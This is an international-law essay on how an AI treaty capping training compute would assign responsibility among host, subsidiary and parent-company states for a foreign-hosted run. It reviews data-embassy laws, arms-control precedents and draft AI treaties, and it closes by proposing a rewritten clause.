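Bahrain keeps authority over the buildings, but its *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* places a foreign customer's content in designated Bahraini data centers under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's own state. That state's courts and authorities can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the content, and Bahrain's courts must help enforce their final orders. "Content" covers software, data and any "computational results" the customer obtains, which would presumably include a trained AI model.

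If state D in the example had such a law, exclusive jurisdiction over the model would go to state B, because the customer is the subsidiary, even though B may have no chips and no engineers. The operator's home state, A, would gain no jurisdiction. D would keep its authority over the building, the electricity, the chips and the operator, so it could still order the operator not to host large runs. But D's police could not demand content, which would be most of the evidence of what the run was doing. Bahrain's cabinet can withdraw the privilege from a state or a data center, but the law continues to apply for another 120 days, long enough for ten runs.

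Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law goes further. Its communications regulator put the draft out for consultation from 14 April to 14 May 2025, according to CST (2025). Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) summarizes its three kinds of hub:

- In a *private hub*, a foreign government (the "guest country") runs its own data center and has full responsibility for operating it.
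- In an *extended hub*, a company runs the data center under an agreement with the guest country, which must make sure that the company complies with the rules.
- In a *virtual hub*, an approved cloud provider hosts foreign customers, and the law of each customer's state governs its data, much as in Bahrain.

The extended hub would settle part of the argument about "control". If state A signed such an agreement for its cloud company's site, it would have promised Saudi Arabia to keep the company, and any local subsidiary the agreement covered, within the rules. It could then hardly claim to the parties to an AI treaty that it had no power over the site. A private hub is simpler still, because whatever a government does in its own data center counts as an act of the state.

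In each case, Saudi authorities could still intervene in emergencies and end an agreement to protect national interests. If they ended one, privileges in a private or extended hub would continue for as long as the agreement with the guest country provides, and those in a virtual hub might continue for 120 days.

The Saudi law does not seem to be in force. ComplexDiscovery still called it a draft in May 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July, does not list it among the year's new measures, but it covers only some of them. Access to chips was at least one motive for the draft. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected embassy status to help the kingdom get American AI chips that export controls had blocked. Washington then dropped its planned controls, which may have weakened that motive.

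The United Arab Emirates has taken a more commercial approach. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centers. OpenAI's part, Stargate UAE, is due to account for one gigawatt. In August, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) still treated the agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as plans.

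The 2025 announcements left the Abu Dhabi campus under Emirati jurisdiction, so the Emirates would answer for it as the host. The case that the United States controls the campus would also be unusually strong, because American companies would run the machines and US export licences would set the conditions. The campus is at least as likely as any other commercial site to meet the wide reading of "control".

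Other governments may act before lawyers settle which state answers for a foreign-owned data center. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran evidently gave more weight to the facility's American ownership than to Bahrain's jurisdiction over it.

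### Could a host sign its duty away?

A host state's arrangements for a foreign-owned data center would almost certainly not release it from an "or" clause, although they could make its duty much harder to carry out. To escape the clause, the host would have to remove every link the clause lists, and none of these arrangements transfers territory.

Under the law of treaties, a state also may not use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so a law like Bahrain's would be no defense. An agreement between two governments, such as Luxembourg's with Estonia, cannot take away the rights of other states without their consent. If sixty states had joined an AI treaty, two of them could not agree between themselves that one no longer had obligations to the other fifty-eight.

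The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Waite and Kennedy* (1999). Germany had given the European Space Agency immunity from its courts, so two men who had worked for the agency could not sue it there. The Court accepted the immunity, partly because the men had other remedies. But it held that states cannot escape their human rights duties in a field by handing that field to an international organization and granting it immunity. Another court might not extend this human rights ruling to arms control, but the reasoning fits data embassies well.

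Hosts can fairly reply that a duty to make reasonable efforts does not require efforts that another agreement forbids. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain surrounded the building for eleven days and then let everyone inside leave the country. Few people would say that Britain failed in its duty to prevent crime on its territory, because the law on embassies barred its police from entering.

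But every state needs embassies, and nearly all states accept the rules that protect them. A data embassy, by contrast, is a business arrangement whose terms the host helps to write. If D signs away its right to find out what is running and keeps no other way to stop it, signing is itself a failure of diligence. D could then be responsible well before anyone starts a banned run. D can avoid this by insisting on exceptions in the agreement, for example for treaty inspections.

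Current advice to hosts does not go that far. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for these agreements. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the framework calls for a log of every request for access to the data, reviewed by an independent body such as a joint commission. Such a log would record who asked to see the data, but not how many chips a customer used.

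The problem is worst when the guest country has not joined the AI treaty. That country could run a private hub in D without violating the treaty, and D would be answerable for a building it is not allowed to enter. In the same situation, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to prove that it took all necessary measures.

### When the host cannot see what the chips are doing

Even without an embassy agreement, most host states will have trouble telling what a data center computes. An inspector who walks past a rack of chips can see that they are switched on, but not what they are computing. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a mode that encrypts a customer's data while the chip works on it, so that even the operator can't read it.

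Electricity use is not much help either. The example's 10,000 chips draw roughly 14 megawatts, including servers and cooling. On a campus of the size planned in Abu Dhabi, that would be

14 ÷ 5,000 = 0.28% of the power

A host could easily miss a run of that size if it only read the meter.

The operator's bills are more useful. The subsidiary rents 10,000 chips for 1.01 million seconds, or about 281 hours, which comes to 2.81 million chip-hours. An official who knows this and the chip's maximum speed can work out the most the customer could have computed:

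10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 1.01 × 10^6 ≈ 1 × 10^25 FLOP

The run took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate is double the actual figure, but it is good enough to pick out the customers who deserve a closer look, and it requires no access to their data. However, a bill does not show whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one for millions of users, and a customer can divide its work among several accounts or data centers. The host would also need to know who the customers are and which of them belong to the same group.

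These records affect what due diligence requires of a host state, because almost any government can require operators to report customers who rent more than a certain number of chips. A host that has no such rule can't convincingly claim that encryption kept it from knowing about a training run. If it does have the rule, it may still have met its duty even when it misses a run that a customer has skillfully split up.

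The operator's home state can sometimes get more information than the host. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data to the government, wherever the companies store it. A could use a similar law to get the bills from headquarters even if D never asked for them. This is a practical reason to bind both states. D may object to A collecting information about activities on D's soil, and the researchers expect that home states would have to negotiate their claims with hosts.

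### A host outside the treaty

If D has not joined the treaty, no state has a duty based on territory, and other states can be bound only through their links to the data center. State A would have the same duties under each clause as if D had joined. Only the wide reading of "control" would cover a subsidiary that the operator had incorporated in D and ran from there with local staff.

The stakes are large because American companies have so much of the market. About 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, according to a 2025 industry estimate that Richardson and colleagues use. They add the American-operated share of the rest:

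0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76, or 76%

If a treaty made home states answer for their operators abroad, it could reach about 76% of world capacity even if only the United States joined. A treaty based on territory alone would reach 54%. The 76% figure is optimistic because it counts operators by headquarters and treats investment as capacity, and the researchers warn that missing Chinese data may inflate it.

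Jurisdiction through operators is also easy to lose. A host that dislikes A's orders can seize the site or make the operator sell it to a local firm. A could then no longer stop runs there, though the chips would still work. Brookings raises a broader worry that a host could gain leverage over American decisions because the data centers would be so expensive to move.

Some hosts never depended on American or Chinese operators. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable operator from the United States or China. Taiwan probably could not join the treaty and would need its own arrangement, as it did for nuclear safeguards.

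An AI treaty could also influence a host outside it through chip suppliers. Every AI project in the dataset whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs. The treaty could copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule for suppliers and forbid its parties to sell advanced chips for any data center whose host did not accept inspection. D would then have to choose between staying outside the rules and getting new chips.

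A supply ban would work slowly, because the chips already in D would remain useful for years. It would also push D towards suppliers outside the treaty. If China stayed out and could make enough good chips, D would not have to choose.

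## Which state would answer for a training run by an overseas subsidiary?

A data center stays in one place, but a company can choose for each training run which subsidiary does the work, whose chips it uses and which engineers take part. In the running example, a parent company from home state A owns a subsidiary incorporated in state B, and the subsidiary uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on chips in host state D.

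Suppose a treaty bans this run. One published draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, from the website of a 2025 book against building superhuman AI, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the example's run. Suppose also that A, B and D have all joined, and that a local company in D runs the data center, so that A has no link through the operator. The run can then take four forms:

- In a *local run*, the subsidiary uses chips and engineers in B.
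- In a *rented run*, it rents chips in D and hires local engineers there. It has only a registered office in B.
- In a *remote run*, it still rents the chips in D, but the parent's engineers start and watch the job from their desks in A.
- A *state-backed run* is a rented run that A's government pays for or authorizes.

### Which states each clause binds

In the table, training counts as taking place where the chips are. In every row except the second, the parent only holds the shares, though it also supplies the engineers in the remote run.

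| Clause | Local run | Rented run | Remote run | State-backed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention without its assistance ban | One: B | One: D | Several: A, D | One: D |
| Chemical convention with its assistance ban, if the parent helps | Several: A, B | Several: A, D | Several: A, D | Several: A, D |
| Biological convention, narrow reading | One: B | One: D | One: D | One: D |
| Biological convention, broad reading | One: B | Several: B, D | Several: A, B, D | Several: B, D |
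| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III(1) | One: B | One: D; arguably also B | Several: A, D; arguably also B | One: D; arguably also A and B |
| Additional Protocol, test for state-backed research | None | None | None | One: A |

The two weapons conventions treat the remote run differently because their wording differs slightly. The chemical convention requires a state to prohibit *people and companies* on its territory from undertaking banned activities, so A has a duty if the engineers are in A. The biological convention requires a state to prevent the *development* of weapons within its territory, so A's duty depends on where the development happens.

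The duties in the nuclear rows are weaker. Under Article III(1) a state must accept inspection, and under the Additional Protocol it only has to declare the run. Where the last row has "None", the state where the work happens might still have to make every reasonable effort to report it.

If the state with the chips has not joined the treaty, it no longer belongs in any cell of the table. The narrow reading of the biological convention then binds no state in any of the four runs. The chemical convention without its assistance ban binds a state only in the remote run, but with the ban it still binds state A in all four.

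### Why the home state drops out of a rented run

Two rules keep State A, the parent company's home state, from having to answer for a subsidiary's training run on rented computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty concerning nationals abroad covers only human beings, and a company is a national of the state where it was incorporated, which for the subsidiary is State B. Extending the duty to companies would therefore not be enough to make A answer for the run.

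The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have in effect tried this. *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), from the BWC's Seventh Review Conference, reproduces the text they agreed in 2006, which calls on them to apply their laws to acts anywhere by "natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", if their constitutions allow it. A government that followed this advice would cover its companies' foreign branches. In a rented run, though, the advice applies to B, where the subsidiary has its registered office, and not to A, where the owners are.

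B could still fine the subsidiary or remove it from the company register. That might deter a company that wants to keep trading, but it would not stop a twelve-day run.

### Money, weights and instructions

A ban on assistance applies to the parent even though the subsidiary is a separate company, because it covers what the parent itself does. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, in FAS's *Article I*, covers help to "anyone", and state A must also impose it on people and companies in its territory.

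A parent could help its subsidiary from A's soil in several ways. The most obvious is money. The run needs 2.81 million chip-hours, and if a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the bill is

2.81 million × $2.50 ≈ $7.0 million

A small subsidiary is unlikely to have that much to spare, so the parent will probably have to send it. The parent could also send model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the subsidiary to start from. An email telling the subsidiary's director to begin would be enough to "induce" the run.

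Few subsidiaries could train a large model without such help, since they normally use the group's code, data and budget. The second row of the table is therefore more realistic than the first for most companies.

The ban has weak points. A parent may have provided the money years earlier for general purposes, or may deliberately avoid learning what the subsidiary is doing. At least one country's chemical weapons law covers reckless as well as intentional help, a standard that would make it risky to send $7 million without asking what it was for. The parent could also pay through another subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. But if someone at headquarters gave the order, that person induced the run from A's territory.

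A would answer for less than D, because D must prohibit the run itself, while A must outlaw and prosecute the parent's help. If A has a proper law and enforces it, A has probably met its duty even if the parent secretly helps. But the case will often depend on bank records and emails at the parent's headquarters, and A's police are the ones who can search there.

The biological convention's duty to police private conduct would not work this way, because its list of banned activities omits assistance. A separate article restricts transfers, and the 2006 review conference called for export controls to enforce it, according to text reproduced by the BWC Seventh Review Conference. If an AI treaty copied this model, A would be expected to stop the parent from exporting weights to the subsidiary for a banned run, but not from sending it money or instructions. Review conferences have also asked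 governments to prevent private acts that would violate any part of the convention, which narrows this gap for states that comply with the request.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even less useful. In Rockwood's summary, the nuclear-weapon states may not help a non-nuclear-weapon *state* make or acquire nuclear weapons. This rule restrains governments from helping other governments, so it would not cover one company helping another.

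The biological list could make A answerable on different grounds, because it includes acquisition. If the parent copies the finished model to its computers in A, it acquires the model there, and A must prevent that. This would apply only if the AI treaty banned possessing the products of forbidden runs as well as the runs themselves. Even then, the parent could avoid the rule by leaving the model in D and using it over the internet.

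### Work that the government backs

The Additional Protocol's test for research depends on links between the research and a government, so it produces almost the opposite pattern. Under this test, A would answer for the fourth run but not the first three.

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of such links. The guidelines do not bind states, but they contain useful model entries. In one, the imaginary state of Ruritania declares a nuclear waste study it takes part in, even though the work happens at a center in neighboring Uratopia. In another, Ruritania declares a software project that one of its ministries sponsors jointly with private utilities. If the same approach applied to AI, A could not avoid declaring a run by paying only part of the $7 million.

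The worldwide scope of this test seems to have attracted little debate. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that a draft from late 1996 covered research "carried out anywhere in" the declaring state. The final text has only "carried out anywhere". The review describes the chairman's next revision as merely editorial, but at some point the removal of "in" extended the duty from the state's territory to the whole world. The chairman did agree with Britain that the article covered all research linked in any way to the state.

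The 1996 draft had only "authorized". The word "specifically" was added later, which is further evidence that an ordinary business licence does not count. An earlier draft also listed research that the state "owned". The negotiators dropped that word, but ownership is still a link under the guidelines. A government that owned an AI company might therefore have to declare the company's foreign training runs, even if a private competitor's government did not have to declare similar ones.

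Private research got the weaker rule mainly because governments doubted they could find out about it. Germany explained that industry and universities planned and paid for much of its nuclear research without having to register it. Japan could not guarantee that private firms' reports would be correct. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the weaker article, but the chairman moved it, and nobody objected at the next meetings. Mexico warned that the weaker article's phrase "every reasonable effort" might create loopholes.

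Germany's argument is less convincing for a run that needs 10,000 chips, because the company that rents out the chips knows about it. But a home government may still know nothing about a rented run abroad. The test also discourages governments from regulating foreign subsidiaries. If A required a licence for each large run by its companies' foreign subsidiaries, it would have "specifically authorized" the runs it approved and would have to declare them, whereas it would have nothing to declare if it didn't regulate the subsidiaries.

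Under a clause like the chemical convention's, A's own officials could also be criminally liable for a state-backed run, if A's law applies to them. Sims mentions that Australia's and Canada's chemical weapons acts expressly bind the government.

### At the chips, the keyboard or the headquarters?

The results so far depend on the assumption that training takes place where the chips are. *If Anyone Builds It* forbids each party to permit a banned run by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but does not define where a run takes place. The older treaties are little help because nobody could make nerve gas remotely from another country.

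The natural answer is the state where the chips are, because they do the computing and use the electricity, and inspectors can find them. An American appeals court took a similar view of data in 2016, when prosecutors wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could have retrieved the emails from the United States, but the court held that the relevant conduct, the invasion of the customer's privacy, would take place in Ireland.

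This answer works badly when the chips are in several countries. In 2024 a start-up called Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. That took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but a larger run could use the same method. If a company split the example's run evenly between six states, each would host

5 × 10^24 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83 × 10^24 FLOP

Each country's share of the training run is below the limit of 10^24 operations. A government that counted only the operations on its own territory would find no violation, so the treaty must apply the limit to the whole run.

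The argument for giving jurisdiction to A, where the engineers work, is that only people can commit offences, and the engineers choose the data, start the training run and repair it when it fails. Computer crime law already gives weight to both the user's location and the computer's. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention requires each party to have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, and the official commentary includes attacks from abroad on computers there. But an engineer can log in from a hotel in a country outside the AI treaty, and a twelve-day run may need only a few hours of human attention. Investigators would also have to prove where the engineer was during those hours.

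A company's headquarters is harder to move than a laptop, and the people there decide whether to fund a training run. Congress made a comparable choice in 2018, while the Microsoft case was before the Supreme Court, when it required American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. That rule works because it doesn't depend on location. Saying that training physically happens in a boardroom would stretch the word "territory" too far, so a treaty meant to bind the parent company's state would do better to use an ownership or headquarters test openly.

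| Where training takes place | Change to the table if this place is added | Change if it is the only place that counts |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | None | None |
| The keyboard | A joins the remote run on the narrow biological reading | D can drop out of the remote run |
| The parent's headquarters | A joins every run under the two weapons conventions and Article III(1) | B and D can drop out of every run |

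The last column shows why a treaty should not assign a run to a single place. Only D's police can enter the building, so it would be foolish to release D from responsibility because an engineer works elsewhere. The best rule is that a run takes place wherever any substantial part of it does, which includes both where the chips are and where the engineer works.

Many runs would then each be the responsibility of more than one state, and those states would need to know which of them should report. Negotiators faced this problem in the 1990s, in talks on a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A draft by the convention's Ad Hoc Group dealt with facilities on one state's territory but in a place under another's jurisdiction or control. One bracketed option excused the territorial state from declaring these facilities, while another required it to report that they were there.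 The talks collapsed in 2001 without producing a protocol.

Reporting is clearly the better option for AI, because D can report that a customer has rented 10,000 chips and A can then ask the parent what they are for.

### The engineers' nationality

If the parent gives no help, the only possible link under the chemical convention between A and a training run on rented computers is the nationality of the people who work on it. The engineers in the example are locals, but if one of them were a citizen of A, A would need a criminal law that covered that person's work in D.

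A state's authority over individual staff can be powerful where experts are scarce. In October 2022 the United States forbade "U.S. persons", including citizens and permanent residents, to support certain advanced chip factories in China without a licence. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. By covering permanent residents, the rule also closed a gap in the chemical convention, which requires states to extend their criminal law abroad only to their nationals.

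But nationality is a poor way to decide which state answers for a run. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied leading researchers at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, but a nationality rule would give China duties over many people who work for American companies. If a team had citizens of eight states, all eight states would need a law covering their citizens' work, and perhaps none of them would know about the run or be able to stop it. The rule is still worth having as a deterrent, because engineers want to be able to go home.

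### Moving the run or selling the subsidiary

A run can change countries halfway through. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the records needed to continue. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this might take up 1.4 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take

1.4 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

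If the subsidiary stops the run after six days in D and resumes it in another country, D can no longer stop it, and the new host may not know about it. D remains responsible for any negligence during the first six days. The links to A and B do not change when the run moves, and this is the main argument for having them.

In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a case that combined several of these moves. Engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding data to train AI models on rented Nvidia chips. The company had first rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore and later set up a Malaysian company to rent them. No treaty banned the work, and the company was trying to get around American limits on selling chips to China. If a clause like the chemical convention's had applied, Malaysia would have been responsible as host, whichever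 company rented the servers. China would have had duties over its citizens in Malaysia and over help from the headquarters. Singapore's link through the subsidiary would have counted only under something like the broad reading of the biological convention, and the company could have ended that link by having a firm elsewhere sign the contract.

Selling the subsidiary would change the table even less, because none of these clauses depends on who holds the shares. A would drop out of the second row once the parent stopped helping, and the buyer's state would replace it only if the buyer helped from within that state. Help given before the sale would still be an offence if the parent knew about the planned run. A promise to buy the finished model would also be an offence, because it gives the subsidiary a reason to train it. A genuine sale would free the parent from the ban, but the parent would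 also lose the model.

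## How do draft AI treaties assign responsibility, and how could the clause be rewritten?

The AI treaty drafts published so far mostly rely on the word "jurisdiction" and leave it undefined. Under most of the older arms-control clauses, a parent company's home state is responsible for a subsidiary's training run on rented computers only if someone in that state helps with it. An AI treaty could give the home state a duty of its own that applies whether or not anyone there helps.

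### Fifteen articles from MIRI

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the agreement focuses on hardware because software is much harder to monitor and most AI chips depend on the same three companies.

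The draft identifies the responsible state in several different ways:

| Article | Subject | Words that identify the state |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developing superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" |
| IV | Large training runs | "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| V | Chip clusters | "within their jurisdiction" |
| VIII | Banned research | "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
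| X | Access for inspectors | "the nation in which the site is present" |

The draft agreement never uses the word "control" to determine which state must act. The word appears in names such as "Research Controls division", and in Article XV, which requires a state that leaves the agreement to destroy its chip clusters or move them to "control" approved by the coalition's council. The notes on inspections quote the Chemical Weapons Convention's "jurisdiction or control" as a precedent, but the draft's own paragraph mentions only the site's location. The host state alone would therefore be responsible for a data center that another state runs on its territory, whereas the chemical convention has rules on shared duties for such places.

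The difference between Articles I and IV matters for the remote run, where the parent's engineers in A operate chips in D. Article IV applies to whoever conducts the run. The local company that rents out the chips is within D's jurisdiction but doesn't conduct the run, so D could argue that Article IV doesn't require D to do anything. Article I closes this gap because it requires D to prevent attempts to build superintelligence within its borders, and the draft's definitions count an unauthorized run above the limit as such an attempt.

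State B's position depends on whether a company that has only a registered office in B is "within" B's jurisdiction. The same dispute arose over the Biological Weapons Convention, and adding two words to the clause would have settled it.

The parent's home state, A, is harder to bind. Scher and colleagues did consider a case much like this one. Their notes describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and say that Article VIII(4) makes each state responsible for its part. That paragraph bans assistance in unusual detail, including funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and supplying chips. But it has two flaws:

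- It forbids "Parties", meaning states, to assist. It doesn't require them to forbid their companies to assist.
- It covers only "Banned Research", which mainly means work on better training methods and better chips. An oversized run that uses familiar methods violates Article IV, which has no assistance ban.

Read literally, Article VIII does not oblige A's government to stop the parent from sending the subsidiary $7 million for an oversized run, though the government itself may not pay for banned research. A lawyer could instead cite Article I, which forbids parties to "permit" activities that materially advance toward superintelligence and sets no territorial limit on that ban. That argument is doubtful, and a clear clause should make it unnecessary.

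Article I of the draft also restricts ownership, allowing only parties to "own or operate" AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. The notes confirm that private companies may keep their chips, so "parties" presumably includes companies from states that have joined. Article VI instead restricts chip sales by location, with a presumption against sales to non-party states and to "entities outside a Party State". If the operator's home state stayed out and D joined, Article I would seem to bar the operator from running a data center in D, while Article VI would let it buy chips for one.

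These ambiguities would cost time. At the example's speed of 4.95 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the run passes the limit after

10^24 ÷ (4.95 × 10^18) ≈ 202,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. A host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only once the United States and China have both agreed to the inspection. If A, B and D in turn each take five days to reply that another state is responsible, the twelve-day run will be over before the third reply.

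Mistakes could also lead to violence. Article XII allows parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb hardware that somebody is using to build superintelligence. The bombs would fall on D, even if a parent company in A had ordered the run and D knew nothing about it.

The drafters' lack of legal expertise helps explain some of the loose wording. Another version of the text, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that it was not written by experts in international law. The drafters also know that nuclear treaties are an imperfect model. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher points out that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, whereas AI development is mostly private. This difference is a good reason for an AI treaty to say more about companies than the nuclear treaties did.

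### A ban that names no place

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would require each state to "prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a limit, also set at 10^24 FLOP. This main ban does not mention jurisdiction, territory, nationality or control.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds a state for its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise. D would therefore have to prohibit the run. It is an open question whether B and A must also prohibit what their companies do abroad. One could argue that an unlimited ban requires each state to use all its authority, including its authority over its companies abroad. A government that didn't want to police those companies would answer that states take on such duties only when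 a treaty says so, and the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports that answer.

Miotti's list of verbs is better than the biological convention's in one respect, because it includes *use*. A parent company that left the finished model in D would still break the ban when its staff used the model from A.

Jurisdiction appears only near the end of the draft, in an article on additional national rules. It makes each state responsible for regulating developers who engage in dangerous activities "under said State Party's jurisdiction". States must also report "the amount and locations" of large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft does not specify whether an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi belong in the American report, the Emirati one or both. (The draft has an unrelated flaw that would matter in the example. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but most of the operations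 in a modern run are 16-bit or smaller, so the company could claim to be far below the limit.)

An unsigned draft from 2023 stays closer to the wording of arms-control treaties. It includes activities under a state's "control elsewhere", which is nearly the biological convention's "under its control anywhere" and would raise the same argument about whether a government controls what its companies do abroad. The draft's origin is uncertain, but it may be an entry in a student competition whose winners the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, announced in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*. The group put the entries online and waived copyright, which might explain why this copy is unsigned.

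Other proposals define what a treaty should cover but leave the choice of responsible state for later. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a 2025 proposal for a treaty that would apply to private and public models, civilian or military, and give a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause development. If A, B and D each had such an institute, someone would still have to decide which should act first.

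### The convention that governments have signed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Unlike the drafts above, the convention is an official treaty text. It is meant to protect human rights and democracy, and it sets no limit on AI training.

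Article 3 of the convention sets different duties depending on who does the AI work. Each state must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, the state need only "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's rules or by taking other suitable measures. This was a compromise with governments, including the United States, that did not want the convention to bind private companies directly. Like the Additional Protocol's test for nuclear research, the article is strictest where the state itself is involved.

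The article doesn't mention territory, nationality or control. It exempts national defense, as well as research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The run in the example would probably be exempt until the subsidiary released the model.

The table applies the three texts to the rented run, with a parent that only holds the shares.

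| Text | Host state D | Subsidiary's state B | Parent's home state A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Must prevent the run | Arguably the same duty | No clear duty |
| Miotti's draft | Must prohibit the run | Arguably the same duty | Must prohibit use of the finished model in A |
| Council of Europe's convention | Probably no duty before release | Probably no duty before release | Probably no duty before release |

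### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The talks between the United States and China have not produced a treaty text to compare with these. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". Both say the governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

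Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency on keeping AI "under human control". Here "control" has a third meaning, people's power over machines, which drafters who borrow language from these talks will have to distinguish from state control and corporate control.

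The United States also signed a declaration on AI supply chains that November with nine partners, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration is meant to protect supply chains, not to limit AI training.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord.

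This approach avoids much of the trouble with jurisdiction. A parent company can make a promise for its whole group, and its auditor can read the records of a subsidiary in B and a data center in D without asking either government. But the promise covers only companies that choose to make it, and they can drop it when it becomes expensive. If a company breaks its promise in D, D has no agreement to rely on because it never signed one.

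There is good evidence that a home government can, when it wants to, restrain its own AI companies much more forcefully than the accord suggests. *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the American government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by applying export controls to them. It let them return after working with the company on security. But the White House did not publish the framework for evaluating models that it discussed with several companies in August. In a treaty, that would be a serious defect, because other governments couldn't check how the White House applied the framework.

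### A rewritten clause

The clause below is an original proposal that no government or organization has put forward, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation. A "banned run" is a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP in total. The clause begins with the host state.

> 1. Each party shall prohibit and prevent any banned run that takes place wholly or partly in its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A run takes place wherever chips perform at least 10^22 FLOP of it, and wherever staff start or direct it. Each party shall require operators to report in advance any customer who rents more than 1,000 H100 chips or their equivalent.

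The host comes first because its police can enter the building. The second sentence settles the argument over chips and keyboards by counting both, and makes it impractical to escape by splitting a run between countries. To keep every share of the example's run below 10^22 FLOP, the company would need chips in more than

5 × 10^24 ÷ 10^22 = 500 states

"Prevent" usually requires only reasonable effort, so the last sentence adds a specific law that other governments can check. A customer running 1,000 chips at half capacity needs about 23 days to reach the limit, which gives officials some time to notice a customer who stays just below the reporting threshold.

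The burden falls on host countries, some of which have few officials who can recognize a training run. Countries that offer data embassies would object most, because they would have to keep a right of entry for treaty inspections. Cloud companies would dislike handing over customer lists.

> 2. Each party shall also prohibit any company incorporated under its law or headquartered in its territory from carrying out or hosting a banned run anywhere, and from allowing a company under its corporate control to do so. It shall enforce this prohibition against the company within its reach.

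Corporate control would mean a majority stake at each step of the ownership chain, or the power to decide what the subsidiary does. If a company moved its headquarters to another country, its old home state would stay responsible for it for three years.

This paragraph makes A and B responsible for the rented run, even if D never joins the treaty. A can enforce it by fining the parent company at home, as the United States did with Berkshire Hathaway.

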